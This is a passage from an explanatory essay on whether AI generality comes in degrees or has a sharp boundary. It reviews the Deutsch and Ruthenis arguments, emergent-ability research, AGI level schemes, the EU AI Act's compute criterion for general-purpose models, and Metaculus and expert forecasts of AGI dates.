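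Tools can also fill some of the gaps. Krakauer compares testing a model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. A model that is poor at arithmetic can use a calculator, and one that forgets can search its notes. With its tools, a model may have a much more even profile than it has alone.

This objection is weaker when nearly every job requires the missing ability. An employer can easily avoid giving a system music to judge, but it is much harder to find work that never requires remembering what someone said last week. A person who has to repeat the instructions every morning may lose much of the time that the system saves. How much a gap matters therefore depends on how often the work requires the ability and how easily someone else can supply it. None of the averages measure either factor. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise say that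 their score does not directly predict automation or economic effects.

An assessor who doesn't know how people will use the system should publish the whole profile, including the narrow scores behind each domain. If a single number is also necessary, it should come with its weights, the type of average and the lowest domain score. When the use is known, the assessor should weight the domains by how often the work needs them, and test whole jobs that combine several abilities. Testing 50 such jobs would probably be a better guide than any formula for averaging separate scores.

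## Checking for a sharp boundary between narrow and general

Every measure described so far can give a system an intermediate score. A sharp natural boundary between narrow and general systems could still exist, because a continuous scale can span one. The physicist David Deutsch and the AI safety writer Thane Ruthenis have both argued in some detail that such a boundary exists, and both start from a fact about computers.

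A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any calculation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Even very simple systems can be Turing-complete. One example is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A supercomputer is much faster, but it can't calculate anything that Rule 110 can't. But a machine slightly too simple to be Turing-complete can never do some of these calculations, however long it runs. So at least one important ability is either present or absent.

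### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks that minds are similar. He makes the case in several places, including *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019), a 2012 essay that the Oxford Martin School reprinted in shortened form, and his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes at length. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

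1. Given enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can emulate anything that a physical object does.
2. A brain is a general-purpose computer. Its hardware therefore limits only its speed and memory, and technology can add more of both.
3. Thinking means creating new explanations, by guessing and then criticising the guesses. Everything that thinks does this in fundamentally the same way.
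4. If people could never understand some part of the world, even with unlimited speed and memory, that part would be as good as supernatural. Deutsch sees no reason to believe in such a thing.
5. So anything that can create explanations at all can, in principle, reach every explanation there is.

Deutsch calls such a mind a universal explainer. He thinks people are universal explainers and apes are not, and that the first AGI will arrive in a "jump to universality" from something much less powerful. Since people and chimpanzees have very similar DNA, he finds it plausible that a single idea separates today's programs from an AGI, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

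He also argues that steady improvement wouldn't count against his view, because a chatbot can imitate a person more and more convincingly without getting any closer to thinking. In the book he calls part of this a guess. He accepts that there could be intermediate levels of universality, and says only that he knows of no plausible argument for them.

### Ruthenis's single mechanism

Ruthenis's essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment* (2023) is mainly about why advanced AI would be hard to control. It rests on the belief that a system either is an AGI or isn't, "with nothing in-between". The argument can also be written as premises:

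1. People can imagine and reason about any mathematical object. They can also bundle complicated things into simpler ones, such as a series of chess moves into a strategy or a crowd of traders into a market.
2. Everything in the world can be described mathematically, so people can in principle understand anything. The limits of their memory are only a matter of quantity.
3. The world is too large to fit inside any mind that lives in it, so every mind has to work with simplified models. It can't know in advance what kind of model it will need next, so it has to be able to build any kind.
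4. Any generally capable system must therefore have the same ability that people have.

In the comments, Ruthenis divides this ability into building models of any kind and making plans with whatever model is supplied. For example, a person who hears the rules of a new game can work out some tactics before playing it, but an animal that finds a new fruit has to taste it, and learns at the same time what the fruit is and whether to eat it. Ruthenis thinks the planning part is either present or absent because it depends on Turing-completeness.

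The essay's other analogy is probability theory. A few reasonable requirements determine the rules for reasoning under uncertainty, and Ruthenis suspects that the world similarly allows only one way of being generally intelligent.

Ruthenis doesn't expect the boundary to be obvious from outside. When the mechanism first forms, it may have little computing power, and the rest of the system may usually ignore it. Similarly, modern humans were hunter-gatherers for many thousands of years before they built cities. The essay therefore separates the mechanism's appearance from the later takeoff in the system's abilities. If that is right, the mechanism could appear suddenly while measured breadth hardly changed.

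### What universality leaves out

Both arguments are about what a system could do with enough time and memory, whereas breadth, as defined here, is about what it can do with the time and memory it has. Suppose, for example, that a salesman wants the shortest route through 30 cities and back. A program that checks every route at a billion a second would need about 10,000 times the age of the universe. A better program can find the answer on the same computer in under a second. An assessor has to distinguish between these programs and can't do so on the basis of universality.

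Deutsch himself raises the travelling salesman problem in *David Deutsch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He accepts that many such problems would take people longer than the age of the universe to solve, but replies that people can add speed and memory until they match any other thinker. His claim is then about people together with equipment they may have one day. Hassabis's definition of "general" has the same difficulty, because it also allowed unlimited time and memory.

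A laptop is a general-purpose computer, but while it runs a chess engine it can only play chess. Similarly, universal hardware could run a program for explaining things, but the program already on it may not be able to find every explanation. Deutsch therefore treats hardware and software separately, and the software half of the argument depends on premise 4, which seems too strong. One mind might be unable to come up with guesses that another makes easily, without anything supernatural being involved.

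Deutsch answers that people could always emulate the other mind, with pencil and paper if necessary. But a commenter on the forum post points out that carrying out the steps isn't the same as understanding them. At kindergarten age, the commenter could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, but wouldn't have known why the rules worked and couldn't have worked them out again after forgetting them. The commenter accepts that hardware built seamlessly into the brain might bring real understanding, but an assessor would have to treat a person with such hardware as a new system.

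Ruthenis's version has a similar problem. One commenter notes that engineers built Turing-complete computers decades ago and have since combined them with planning algorithms in many ways. AIXI, the theoretical agent described earlier, plans using every model that a computer can represent, and the limited versions built so far are not especially capable. Ruthenis replies that a system needs a special algorithm to plan well with models it has made itself. If so, Turing-completeness gives little reason to think that the algorithm is all or nothing. A planner might use spatial models well and social ones badly, or cope with ten moving parts but not fifty.

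The analogy with probability theory doesn't do much to support a sharp boundary either. There may be one mathematically ideal way to reason, but real reasoners approximate it to different degrees. For example, people make well-known mistakes with probabilities but still reason about them well enough to run insurance companies.

### Do people meet the standard?

If people are the example of a universal mind, every person should have one. In a national survey, 21% to 24% of American adults had trouble with tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel asked Deutsch whether these adults could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that nothing about their brains prevents it, but they would first have to learn a great deal of an unfamiliar culture. Most have no wish to, just as his colleague Brett Hall will never want to speak Mandarin enough to learn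 it.

He made an exception for severe brain damage, and added that near the borderline there is "not that much difference" between the two cases. This is awkward for him, because gradual damage must then take a brain across a boundary that is supposed to be sharp. Real programs often lose some functions and keep others, and so do people after a stroke. This weakens one reply he could make, that a brain is like a computer program, which either runs or crashes however slowly its memory fails.

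Others doubt that people are universal. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says they aren't, because they can't learn to play chess as well as the best programs within the time limits of the game. A commenter on Ruthenis's essay points out that conscious reasoning, the flexible part of the mind, can reliably follow only tens of steps. Another commenter accepts the threshold but thinks people are barely over it, since turning one into an aeronautical engineer takes years of education, and compares them to programming languages that are technically Turing-complete but painful to use.

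The last comparison seems about right. It is consistent with the boundary Deutsch and Ruthenis describe, but it places most of the differences people care about on one side of that boundary.

### What behaviour would reveal the mechanism?

Deutsch doesn't think a fixed test could identify an AGI. An AGI chooses its own goals, so it might refuse to take the test, and there is no right output to compare with its answer. He thinks people will recognise one when they see it. He told Naval Ravikant, in *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of what it is. When Patel asked what could falsify his claim that every interesting problem is soluble, Deutsch said the claim is a philosophical theory that no experiment could refute.

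David Deutsch has described one kind of evidence that would convince him a system is generally intelligent. At an event that SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates to 24 September 2025, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, asked him to imagine that a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with gravity, and could explain how it did so and why it chose that problem. Deutsch said this would convince him, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. Failing this test would be little evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, because no physicist has solved the problem either.

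It is hard to tell from an animal's behaviour whether the animal is being creative. Patel described a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle, which it has never seen another cat do. He thought this looked like forming a theory and testing it. Deutsch attributed it to inherited programs that are sophisticated enough to cope with new surroundings, as when a wolf chasing a rabbit avoids a pattern of trees it has never met before. In his view, a better sign of creativity is telling a story about the wolf, which no animal can do. Both accounts fit what the cat did, so its behaviour doesn't show which is right.

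Ruthenis finds the same difficulty with language models. A model can correctly use a made-up variable name in a calculation, but it may only be inserting the name into a procedure it already has. Ruthenis suggests that the models of 2023 did everything this way, choosing from an enormous stock of such procedures. Learning a new game wouldn't disprove this, since the game might be similar to others in the training data. A defender of this view could dismiss even the steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026.

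The essay proposes inventing a new field of science on the spot as definitive proof, but says that a weak AGI would fail this test too. It also concedes that a large enough stock of procedures would eventually amount to full general intelligence, though this would probably be a very wasteful way to get there. So the mechanism is apparently neither necessary for a system to be as broad as a person nor enough to make it broad.

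### The case for degrees

The simplest evidence that generality comes in degrees is that intermediate systems exist. A chatbot with a calculator is more general than the calculator alone, however an assessor weights the tasks, because it can do everything the calculator can and much more. There is still much that a person can do and the chatbot can't. A commenter on Ruthenis's essay says it would be strange to give GPT-4 a zero for general intelligence, and most people who have used it would probably agree.

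Animals also differ in what they can learn. According to the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mice can learn their way through a maze, while people can learn stranger and more complicated things and combine them better. Here too, we observe only that both species learn and that people learn more. Deutsch would reject the interpretation that a mouse has a little of what people have a lot of.

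A commenter asked Ruthenis what the world would look like if there were no threshold. Ruthenis answered that animals' mental abilities would vary much more, people would be worse at applying what they know to new things, and parts of the world would be beyond our understanding. The commenter replied that the world did start out as incomprehensible to people as to any other species, and that understanding it took a long time and a lot of work. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows how much variety to expect among animals.

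Researchers can also raise measured breadth a little at a time, by adding a domain or improving a weak one. How smooth the rise looks depends heavily on the measure. The g-index of Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, for example, uses a scale that is smooth by design. A rule that calls a system general only if it gets full marks in all ten domains of a test would show a sudden change, even if the system improved by one question a week.

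A gradual rise is therefore weak evidence against a boundary. It counts against the idea that breadth jumps as soon as the mechanism appears, but is consistent with Ruthenis's idea that the mechanism appears first and takes effect slowly.

### Sudden jumps in what models can do

A system's score can jump without the system changing from narrow to general, so whether abilities appear suddenly is a separate question. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models gain some abilities abruptly as they get larger. *Emergence* (2025) reports that they define an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. In the typical case, a model gets a few worked examples in its prompt and has to do another. Models up to a certain size do no better than guessing, and larger ones do much better.

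Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how answers were scored. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their case. Scores such as exact match, which give credit only for a completely correct answer, show sharp jumps. If researchers instead measure the probability the model gives to each piece of the right answer, the improvement is smooth and predictable.

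For example, suppose the answer to a sum has eight digits, and the model gets each digit right independently with the same probability.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 1.7% |
| 70% | 5.8% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 100% | 100% |

The left-hand column rises in equal steps, while the right-hand column stays close to zero and then rises sharply. A pass mark has an even stronger effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which an underlying score z rises steadily with the logarithm of a model's size s, as z = a log s + b, but the benchmark reports only whether z is above a threshold. If four models, each ten times larger than the last, have z scores of 40, 50, 60 and 70, and the pass mark is 55, the reported results are fail, fail, pass, pass.

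The jump still matters in practice. A bank that needs all eight digits of an account number has no use for a model that gets seven right, so for the bank the ability does arrive late and suddenly. Schaeffer's point is that the model may have been improving steadily all along, despite the jump.

The scoring probably doesn't explain everything. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who compared models by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, and the threshold remained with continuous scores.

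Researchers also disagree about how many models are needed to establish a jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models and cites Google's PaLM as an example of discontinuous jumps in large ones. But Google trained PaLM in only three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, which is too few to distinguish a discontinuous jump from a steep but continuous rise.

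Sheng Lu and colleagues instead attribute the supposed emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* also covers this explanation. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) adds that, on this account, in-context learning improves predictably in larger models. It also warns that some researchers use "emergent" for any ability that nobody deliberately trained, whether or not it appeared suddenly.

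But in-context learning itself seems to start abruptly. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models. Every model with more than one layer changed suddenly after training on about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before the change, the earlier part of a text helped the models little in predicting the later part, but afterwards it helped much more.

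This may be the closest known match for Ruthenis's mechanism, since it lets a model use new information without retraining. If so, the threshold for generality is very low. Two-layer models pass it, although nobody would call them general, and GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on about 300 billion tokens, would have passed it within the first 2% of its training. Nearly everything that makes today's chatbots broader than a two-layer model came after that point.

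*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers another explanation of the jumps. The researchers trained many models of each size on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. They then tested the models on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the scores fell into a high group and a low group. Depending on the seeds chosen, performance improved either suddenly or smoothly with size.

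Suppose the low group scores 10% and the high group 90%, and the share of models in the high group goes from 20% to 50% to 80% as size increases. The average score then rises smoothly from 26% to 50% to 74%, but a researcher who trains only one model of each size may see the score jump from 10% to 90%. The gap between the groups is real and suggests that a model either finds the general method for addition or doesn't.

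Breadth depends on many skills, so a sudden jump in one of them does not create a sharp boundary between narrow and general systems. If 100 skills each appear suddenly, but at 100 different model sizes, the number of skills rises by one at a time. A sharp boundary would require most of them to appear at about the same size.

### Two bad inferences

Narrow and general AI can be really different without a sharp line between them, though people sometimes conclude otherwise. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving used the comparison of driving to the Bay Area in June 2026. The usual definition of the region includes the nine counties that touch San Francisco Bay, but US government statisticians also use a larger area that includes Santa Cruz. The region has no true edge, but a driver leaving Los Angeles is clearly outside it and one who has parked in San Francisco is clearly inside.

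Philosophers call words like this vague, meaning that they have clear cases on both sides and doubtful ones in between. The doubtful cases don't make the clear ones doubtful, so Deep Blue is a narrow system even if a chatbot is hard to classify. The driver can also tell that San Jose is closer than Los Angeles, and can plan for arriving, without knowing where the edge is.

Generality can change quickly even though it comes in degrees, and assuming that it must change gradually is the other mistake. The driver would pass through every point along the way at any speed, and a plane would cover the same distance in about an hour. An AI system could likewise pass through every intermediate level of breadth in a single week of training.

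Something that varies by degree can also have a real threshold. A commenter on Ruthenis's essay suggests the sum of a geometric series as a model. Suppose a system starts with 100 skills, and each skill enables it to teach itself r more on average, each of which enables r more in turn. If r is below 1, the total comes to 100/(1 − r):

- 200 skills if r is 0.5
- 500 if r is 0.8
- 1,000 if r is 0.9
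- 10,000 if r is 0.99

When r reaches 1, the total has no limit, so a step of only 0.01, from 0.99 to 1, makes an unlimited difference. Nobody has measured r for an AI system, and a real system would run out of time or computing power long before it had infinitely many skills. But the model does show that someone can accept that generality comes in degrees, reject an all-or-nothing mechanism and still expect a sudden change.

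### What would show a boundary

*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a claimed jump on a benchmark survives changes to the scoring rule, the prompt and the part of the benchmark examined, and whether a mechanism inside the model explains it. Passing these checks on one benchmark wouldn't establish a sharp boundary between narrow and general AI, because such a boundary would have to appear in unrelated domains at once.

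A researcher could train models at many closely spaced sizes, with several random seeds for each. Ruthenis thinks the whole transition might take only a few steps of a single training run, so the researcher would have to save copies of each model frequently. The researcher would then teach each copy several unfamiliar subjects that have little in common, such as an invented language, a new board game and the controls of an unfamiliar machine, and use continuous scores to measure how much it learned.

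If there is a boundary, the copies should fall into two groups, with very few in between. Copies in the upper group should be able to learn all the subjects, at least slowly, while the lower group should be able to learn almost none. The gap should remain when the researcher changes the subjects or their weights. If many copies instead learn one or two subjects well and fail at the rest, in every possible combination, that would be good evidence against a boundary.

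The most convincing evidence would come from inside a model. Suppose researchers switched off one component, and the model kept its existing skills but could no longer learn anything new in any domain. It might still play chess well but be unable to follow the rules of a game invented that morning. This would support Ruthenis's idea of a single mechanism. To show that the mechanism is also all or nothing, they would have to weaken the component gradually and find that learning stopped at a definite point in every domain at once.

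## Drawing a line where a level scheme, a law or a forecast needs one

Officials have to decide whether a law applies to a particular model, and forecasters have to agree on what would count as the arrival of AGI. Nobody has shown that a sharp natural boundary exists, so both have to pick a point on a continuous scale. The policy essay Keep the Future Human describes its own categories of AI as "points along continuous spectra rather than sharp divisions".

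Many countries limit how much alcohol a driver may have in their blood. The limit works because more alcohol means more crashes, the police can measure it at the roadside, and drivers can't easily fake the result. It works even though nobody's driving suddenly gets worse at the limit and some people drive badly at much lower levels. A ban on driving while "significantly impaired" would be closer to what legislators care about, but two police officers might disagree about whether the same driver was impaired.

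We can judge a line between narrow and general AI in much the same way. It should serve its purpose, and different people who apply it to the same system should get the same answer. It should also be hard for a developer to move a system across the line without changing what the system can do.

### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out the best-known level scheme, "Levels of AGI", in *Position*. They wanted a common vocabulary for comparing models and discussing risks, like the levels of automation engineers use for self-driving cars. The scheme has five levels of performance above "No AI" but only two classes of breadth. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

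| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
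| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaZero, the protein-structure program AlphaFold | None |

The examples reflect the systems of September 2023. "Skilled adults" are people who already have the relevant skill, so the comparison group for writing in English includes only people who are literate and fluent in it. This is stricter than a comparison with the whole population, and it addresses part of the complaint that "human level" has no specific meaning.

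A general system gets the level it reaches on most tasks. The leading chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at mathematics and most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues called them Emerging AGI. They did not decide what share of tasks is enough for a level, but they expected it to be very high and probably below 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too.

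The missing number, the share of tasks at which a system must be competent, can change the system's level. Suppose a system is competent at 85 of 100 tasks and emerging at the rest. If the required share is 80%, it is a Competent AGI, a level that Morris and colleagues thought might bring rapid social change. If the required share is 90%, it is an Emerging AGI, the same level as the chatbots of 2023. A company that set the share after seeing its own results could choose which level its system reached.

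The list of tasks is also not fixed. Morris and colleagues wanted a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding tasks to, which would be harder to prepare for, but they did not build one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on their scheme by proposing a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. It reports that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition or include robust comparisons with people. Without such comparisons, nobody can work out a system's percentile.

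*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the scheme with making breadth an explicit dimension and with using several levels, so that critics can't dismiss all progress by raising a single threshold. But there is no agreed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks, and the scheme comes from Google DeepMind, whose own models it would rate.

Having only two classes of breadth, narrow and general, causes a different problem. Morris and colleagues list chatbots as Emerging AGI, but they also list leading language models as Competent Narrow AI "for a subset of tasks". This makes some sense, since the same model can do a few things well and many things badly. But it means a model's class depends on which of its abilities the assessor has in mind. A system that covers half of all cognitive domains has no obvious class.

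### Five degrees of breadth

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality comes in degrees and that forecasting a system's effects on society requires knowing how narrow or general it is. They replace the two classes, narrow and general, with five degrees, plus a zero for a system that can't do any task.

| Degree | What the system can do | Their example |
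|---|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one task, without transferring the skill even to closely related domains | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | Master a closely related set of tasks | A Waymo self-driving car |
| G.3 | Succeed in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Succeed in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | Do the entire range of human cognitive tasks | None |

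This is an improvement because it separates a Go program from a car that has to steer, plan a route and obey traffic rules. But the third degree is still so wide that it would hide most of the differences between chatbots. It includes both ChatGPT-3.5, which could only exchange messages, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could operate a web browser.

Whether a system is at G.3 or G.4 also depends on what counts as success and how domains are divided. In the ten-domain test described earlier, GPT-5 got full marks in two domains, at least half marks in five, and at least 40% in eight. It would be at G.3 if success means half marks and at G.4 if it means 40%. Splitting mathematics into several domains could change its degree again.

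Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed the degrees to help with regulation, so they also rate how independently a system acts, how much it can affect its environment, and how complex its goals are. Waymo's car is narrower than ChatGPT-3.5 but two levels higher on both independence and effect on the environment. A mistake by the car can kill someone directly, so a regulator who relied on breadth alone would probably give the car too little attention.

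*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) is more precise and attaches numbers to its levels. The minimum score for generality rises from 0.3 to 0.5, then to 0.90 and finally to 1. Before the audit period, testers must also publish a separate threshold for how fast a system improves itself, which is a good way to stop anyone from adjusting it to fit the result. But how meaningful a generality score of 0.89 is depends on the tasks and weights chosen to calculate it.

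### "Significant generality" in European law

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be part of many other systems. A company that puts such a model on the European market must document it, give information to the firms that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026.

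It makes sense to base these duties on breadth, because a model that can do many things ends up inside many products, and the firms that make them need to know what it can and can't do. But "significant generality", like "significantly impaired", describes what legislators care about without specifying where the line is.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July of that year, offer a substitute. The Commission decided that nobody could feasibly write a precise list of the abilities and tasks required, and it wanted conditions that companies could check easily. Its indicative criterion has two parts:

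- Training the model took more than 10^23 floating-point operations, or FLOP. This is the total number of calculations, not the number per second.
- The model can generate language, as text or audio, or can turn text into images or video.

The Commission chose compute because it combines the size of a model with the amount of training data. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with a billion parameters therefore reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. If one such model trained on 16 trillion tokens and another on 18 trillion, only the second would cross the line, though it would be hard to find a task that only one of them could do.

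The Commission included language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which no other type of output allows to the same extent. It accepted that image and video models usually have a narrower range, but included them because they can produce many different pictures and films.

The Commission chose a threshold of 10^23 FLOP after first considering a lower one. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, shows that an earlier working paper proposed 10^22. The Commission explains that its examples below 10^23 came from universities and other non-commercial groups, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. A model trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP is therefore above the first threshold but below the second. The change seems fine, because the Commission gave a reason connected with the purpose of the law.

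### The worked examples

The criterion is only a presumption. A model that meets it falls outside the definition in the exceptional case where it lacks significant generality, and a broad model falls inside even if it doesn't meet the criterion. The European Commission illustrates this with ten imaginary models. The last column of the table is based on the Commission's assumption that each specialised model can do only its own job competently.

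| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the criterion, according to the Commission? | General-purpose model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model trained on a broad range of writing | 10^24 | Yes | Likely |
| Text model with a small range of tasks | 10^22 | No | No |
| Transcribing speech | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Generating speech from text | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Increasing the resolution of images | 10^24 | Yes | No |
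| Filling in missing parts of images | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Playing chess or video games | 10^24 | No | No |
| Modelling weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No | No |
| Generating music from text prompts and lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Generating sound effects, with poor-quality speech | 10^24 | Yes | No |

The criterion gives the wrong answer for six of the ten models. The Commission picked unusual cases to explain the exceptions, so this is not an error rate, and almost all ordinary chatbots would be like the first row. But all six wrong answers classify a specialised model as general. A model that turns speech into text, for example, generates language but doesn't use it to answer questions or write anything of its own.

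The two image-editing examples don't quite fit the criterion as written. It refers to models that turn text into images, but a model that sharpens a photograph could start from the photograph alone. The Commission still says such a model meets the criterion because it generates images. The exception leads to the right result, but a company reading the two passages could reasonably be confused.

The game-playing model is out of scope on both counts. It generates moves instead of language, images or video, and the Commission describes playing chess or video games as a narrow set of tasks. The second reason reflects a decision about where a domain ends. Agent57's method learned 57 Atari games, which a researcher might call fairly broad, but under the Commission's example it would count as one kind of work. That is probably right for this law, since few firms would build other products on a model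 that only plays games.

The criterion could miss a broad model, though none of the ten examples is such a case. Gato, the multi-task network described earlier, has about 1.2 billion parameters, and training it probably took less than a tenth of the required 10^23 FLOP. A future model might cook, clean and repair furniture through a robot's arms, but if it produced only movements, it would not meet the criterion however much compute its training used. The Commission could still classify either model as general-purpose under the exception if it judged that the model did a wide enough range of tasks competently.

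That judgement brings back the original difficulty. Technology's Legal Edge objects, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), that "significant generality" remains undefined and that companies must still examine their models' abilities closely. The criticism is correct for unusual models, but for most others the criterion saves a lot of work. A company with a large chatbot hardly needs to measure breadth to know that the law applies.

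Compute is harder to game than most tests of ability. A developer who wanted a model to look narrow could train it to fail a benchmark, but could stay under the compute threshold only by using less compute to train it. Stopping just below 10^23 FLOP doesn't guarantee an exemption, because exceptions can include models below the threshold as well as exclude models above it. The Commission has left open the option of using benchmarks later. These would measure breadth more directly, but developers could prepare for them.

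Outsiders may still struggle to apply the criterion because, unlike the companies, they may have to estimate how much compute was used. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the compute threshold and another 126 that might be above it.

The line may also become less accurate with time, because more broad models will fall below 10^23 FLOP if developers learn to train equally broad models with less compute. The Commission says its approach may change as technology and the market develop. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce it. According to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), the Commission formally adopted the guidelines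 in November 2025.

The Act has another compute threshold, at 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities equal to those of the most advanced models. Here the Act uses compute as a stand-in for how capable a model is, as it does elsewhere for how broad it is. Providers of models above this threshold have further duties, such as reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model doesn't have such capabilities.

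### What forecasters are forecasting

A forecast about AGI needs a line that someone can apply years later, possibly to a kind of system that nobody has thought of. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two well-known questions with very different lines. To count as "weakly general", a system has to:

- pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, in which it passes for a person in a text conversation;
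- get at least 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The question about the "first general AI system" has harder requirements. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange images and sound as well as text, and the judges are instructed to ask difficult questions that would expose the computer. It must also score highly in dozens of academic subjects and on programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. Assembling the car requires a robot, whereas many definitions of AGI leave out physical tasks.

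For the weakly general question, Metaculus requires a single system that can be applied to many problems, so four separate programs bundled together wouldn't count. Either a demonstration or a confident and credible statement by the developers is enough. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts of the author's choice vote on it.

These criteria are much clearer than "significant generality", but four tests are a small sample of what people can do. Some of the conditions also have little to do with breadth. A modern language model may well have read more than ten SAT exams on the internet, and its developer has little commercial reason to test it on *Montezuma's Revenge*. A forecast of when the question will resolve therefore depends partly on whether anyone will run the tests properly.

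In a copy of Metaculus's question list from 26 July 2026, the median dates were August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one. In another copy, made at an unclear date after 20 June 2026, they were 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030. The date for the harder definition is a little over four years later in the first copy and a little over three years later in the second.

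The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, defined AGI much more strictly in its panel survey of April and May 2026, as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026). The median expert forecast was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave a median of 2047.

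| Forecasters | Definition | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | Weakly general: four tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | First general: harder tests and a robot | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Expert panel | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

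Both the forecasters and the definition differ between the October 2032 and 2050 forecasts, so we can't tell how much of the 18-year gap comes from each, or treat it all as disagreement about how fast AI is improving. Comparisons that change only one of them are more useful. The Metaculus median moved by three or four years when the definition changed, with largely the same kind of people forecasting. The other median differed by three years between experts and superforecasters, who used the same definition.

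Those figures don't add up to 18, and we shouldn't expect them to. Beating nearly all professionals in every desk job is a much larger step beyond Metaculus's second question than that question is beyond the first, at least in the number of tasks. But the desk-job definition doesn't require assembling a model car, so a system could meet either definition without meeting the other.

The condition makes the gap look smaller than it is. The expert panel's median probability that AGI would arrive before 2100 was 80%. Someone who held both median views would put the unconditional probability of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, so their unconditional median would be later than 2050. Metaculus applies no such condition. In an August 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), forecasters put 2.3% of the probability after 2200.

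I suspect the definition explains more of the gap than the choice of forecasters, because "every occupation" is such a demanding requirement. But people choose to join Metaculus, perhaps because they already expect a lot from AI, and the two groups also answered at different times. Asking both groups both questions on the same day would show which matters more.

Even a fixed question can get very different answers within a year. In August 2025, the median forecast for the weakly general system was 19 April 2027. By 20 June 2026, Metaculus showed 23 June 2028, a date 14 months later. The median was August 2028 in the copy of 26 July and September 2027 in the copy of uncertain date. The definition stayed the same, so these changes came from the forecasters and the news they were reacting to.

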